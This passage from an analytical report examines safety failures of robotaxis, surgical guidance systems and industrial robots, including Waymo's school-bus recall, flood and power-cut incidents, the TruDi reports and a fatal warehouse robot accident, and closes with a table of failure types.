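Waymo could have replayed recorded encounters with school buses through the new release and compared its decisions with those of the old release. A test of average prediction accuracy might have missed the fault. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers.

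#### After the repair

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a further violation, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, but changing the car's driving software would not by itself prevent a remote agent from giving a wrong answer.

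On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the incident total is not public and that the query isn't a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

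The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, and almost a year then passed before the query. If there were ten incidents a month before the repair and five a month afterwards, about three-quarters of all incidents would have come after it, despite the halved rate. A repair that left five a month would still be inadequate for a hazard involving children. To judge the actual repair, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period and which of the later incidents had the original cause.

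### Floods, a power cut and a child behind a car

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The report doesn't explain whether the software misjudged the depth or estimated it correctly but had no suitable response. The two faults would need different repairs, and engineers could have tested which one occurred by staging a flood on a test track.

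As an interim remedy, Waymo kept 3,791 cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It responded similarly after its cars entered closed motorway construction zones at speed. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,871 cars in a June recall for that fault. Shrinking the operational design domain is a sensible emergency measure because the company can do it before it fully understands the fault, but in the case of flooding it relies on predicting where floods will occur.

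During the San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff were slow to answer cars that asked for help. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks staff to confirm what it has detected. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. The company has since given its software information about power cuts so that cars can proceed with fewer requests. A test that cut power to one simulated junction would not have revealed the overload, which appears only when hundreds of cars need help at the same time. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that the malfunctions helped turn some residents against the cars.

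Another open case closely resembles the pedestrian behind the parked van. According to NHTSA, on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before the impact and that, in its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. On the braking figures used earlier, those speeds fit a child who appeared about 8 metres ahead. A safety case that covered only pedestrians 20 metres ahead would not have addressed this collision. Waymo's comparison is incomplete because a careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time.

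### Surgery and warehouses

The best-known injury reports about AI in the operating theatre concern TruDi, a guidance system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It is not a robot, and the surgeon makes every movement. Acclarent, which makes TruDi, added machine learning in 2021. A Reuters investigation in February 2026 found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before that change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured. Many of the reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place, and two patients who had strokes have sued.

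None of this establishes that the AI caused an injury. The reports are unverified, and the comparison doesn't account for how many operations took place in each period. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. A useful test would compare the displayed and true positions of an instrument in a phantom or cadaver under the old and new software, since an error of a few millimetres can be serious near an artery.

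A malfunction in Intuitive's da Vinci robots has a clearer explanation, though it did not involve AI. In November 2013 the company warned hospitals that friction in some robotic arms could make an instrument stall and then suddenly catch up if the surgeon pushed through the resistance. The FDA classified the warning as a recall. A bench test could reveal such a fault by measuring the gap between commanded and actual movement on worn arms.

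The same fault could tear tissue even if the software's tissue model were accurate. Suppose an automated arm is holding tissue at 3.5 newtons when it stalls, and the software keeps commanding it forward until it is 4 millimetres behind its commanded position. If the arm then catches up, and the tissue has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the tension jumps by 2 newtons to 5.5, which is too much for tissue that tears at 5 newtons.

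In November 2023, a robot crushed a technician to death against a conveyor at a vegetable distribution centre in Goseong, South Korea, while he was checking its sensor. The robot lifted boxes onto pallets, a common warehouse task. Early news reports said that it had mistaken him for a box, but police described it to the Associated Press as a simple machine without advanced AI. Security footage suggested that he had approached the robot holding a box, which may have triggered it, but police were still considering a technical defect and human error. A test using a dummy holding a box would have checked whether a box held by a person could trigger the robot. Cutting the power, or allowing only slow movement under the technician's control, would have protected him much better than improving the sensor.

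### Comparing the failures

The cases fall into overlapping types, which differ in how much a single repair is likely to achieve.

| Type of failure | Example | Difficulty in repairing it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing category | Uber's software had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Adding one category leaves others missing |
| Wrong physical assumption | Waymo's software misjudged a vehicle that didn't travel the way it faced | Other things break the same assumption, such as a car sliding on ice |
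| Lost memory | Uber's software erased earlier positions; Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian after a collision | Old positions can mislead if the software attaches them to the wrong object |
| Harmful fallback | Cruise's car pulled over with a person underneath | The new response needs its own tests |
| Ineffective repair | Waymo's school-bus update, if NHTSA confirms the suspicion | The same violation can have several causes |

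Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, which was probably more valuable than adding a crossing goal for pedestrians. Keeping the positions helps with anything the software has trouble classifying, including a wheelchair or a person carrying a ladder. The crossing goal helps only if the software recognises a pedestrian, which it failed to do in Tempe.

In most of the driving cases, the sensors detected the relevant object. Uber's lidar and radar detected the woman, Cruise's camera recorded the trapped pedestrian's legs, and Waymo's car detected the flood. Better sensors might have helped a little, but the larger errors were in interpreting the readings, predicting what would happen next or choosing a response. Sensor range is therefore only part of the evidence needed to show that a car is safe.

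### Cases that nobody investigates

Investigators choose cases because someone was hurt, nearly hurt or filmed something alarming. If a robotaxi makes a wrong prediction on an empty road, usually no one reports it. Uber's software may have changed its labels for other pedestrians many times without hitting anyone, so the Tempe crash can't show how common the fault was. Waymo appears in more of these cases than its competitors partly because it drives far more driverless miles.

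Surgical robots are underrepresented for a different reason, which is that a tear caused by a wrong prediction may look like an ordinary complication.

Investigators also depend on what companies give them. Cruise staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators the day after the crash, but they didn't point it out. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it on video. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

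After investigating a failure, a company can measure how often the same error occurs by searching its logs. If it examined 100,000 encounters with pedestrians and the software had lost an object's history in 2,000 of them, it would know that the fault affected 2% of those encounters, even if only one had ended in a crash. Other companies could search their own logs for the same error before one of their cars hits someone.
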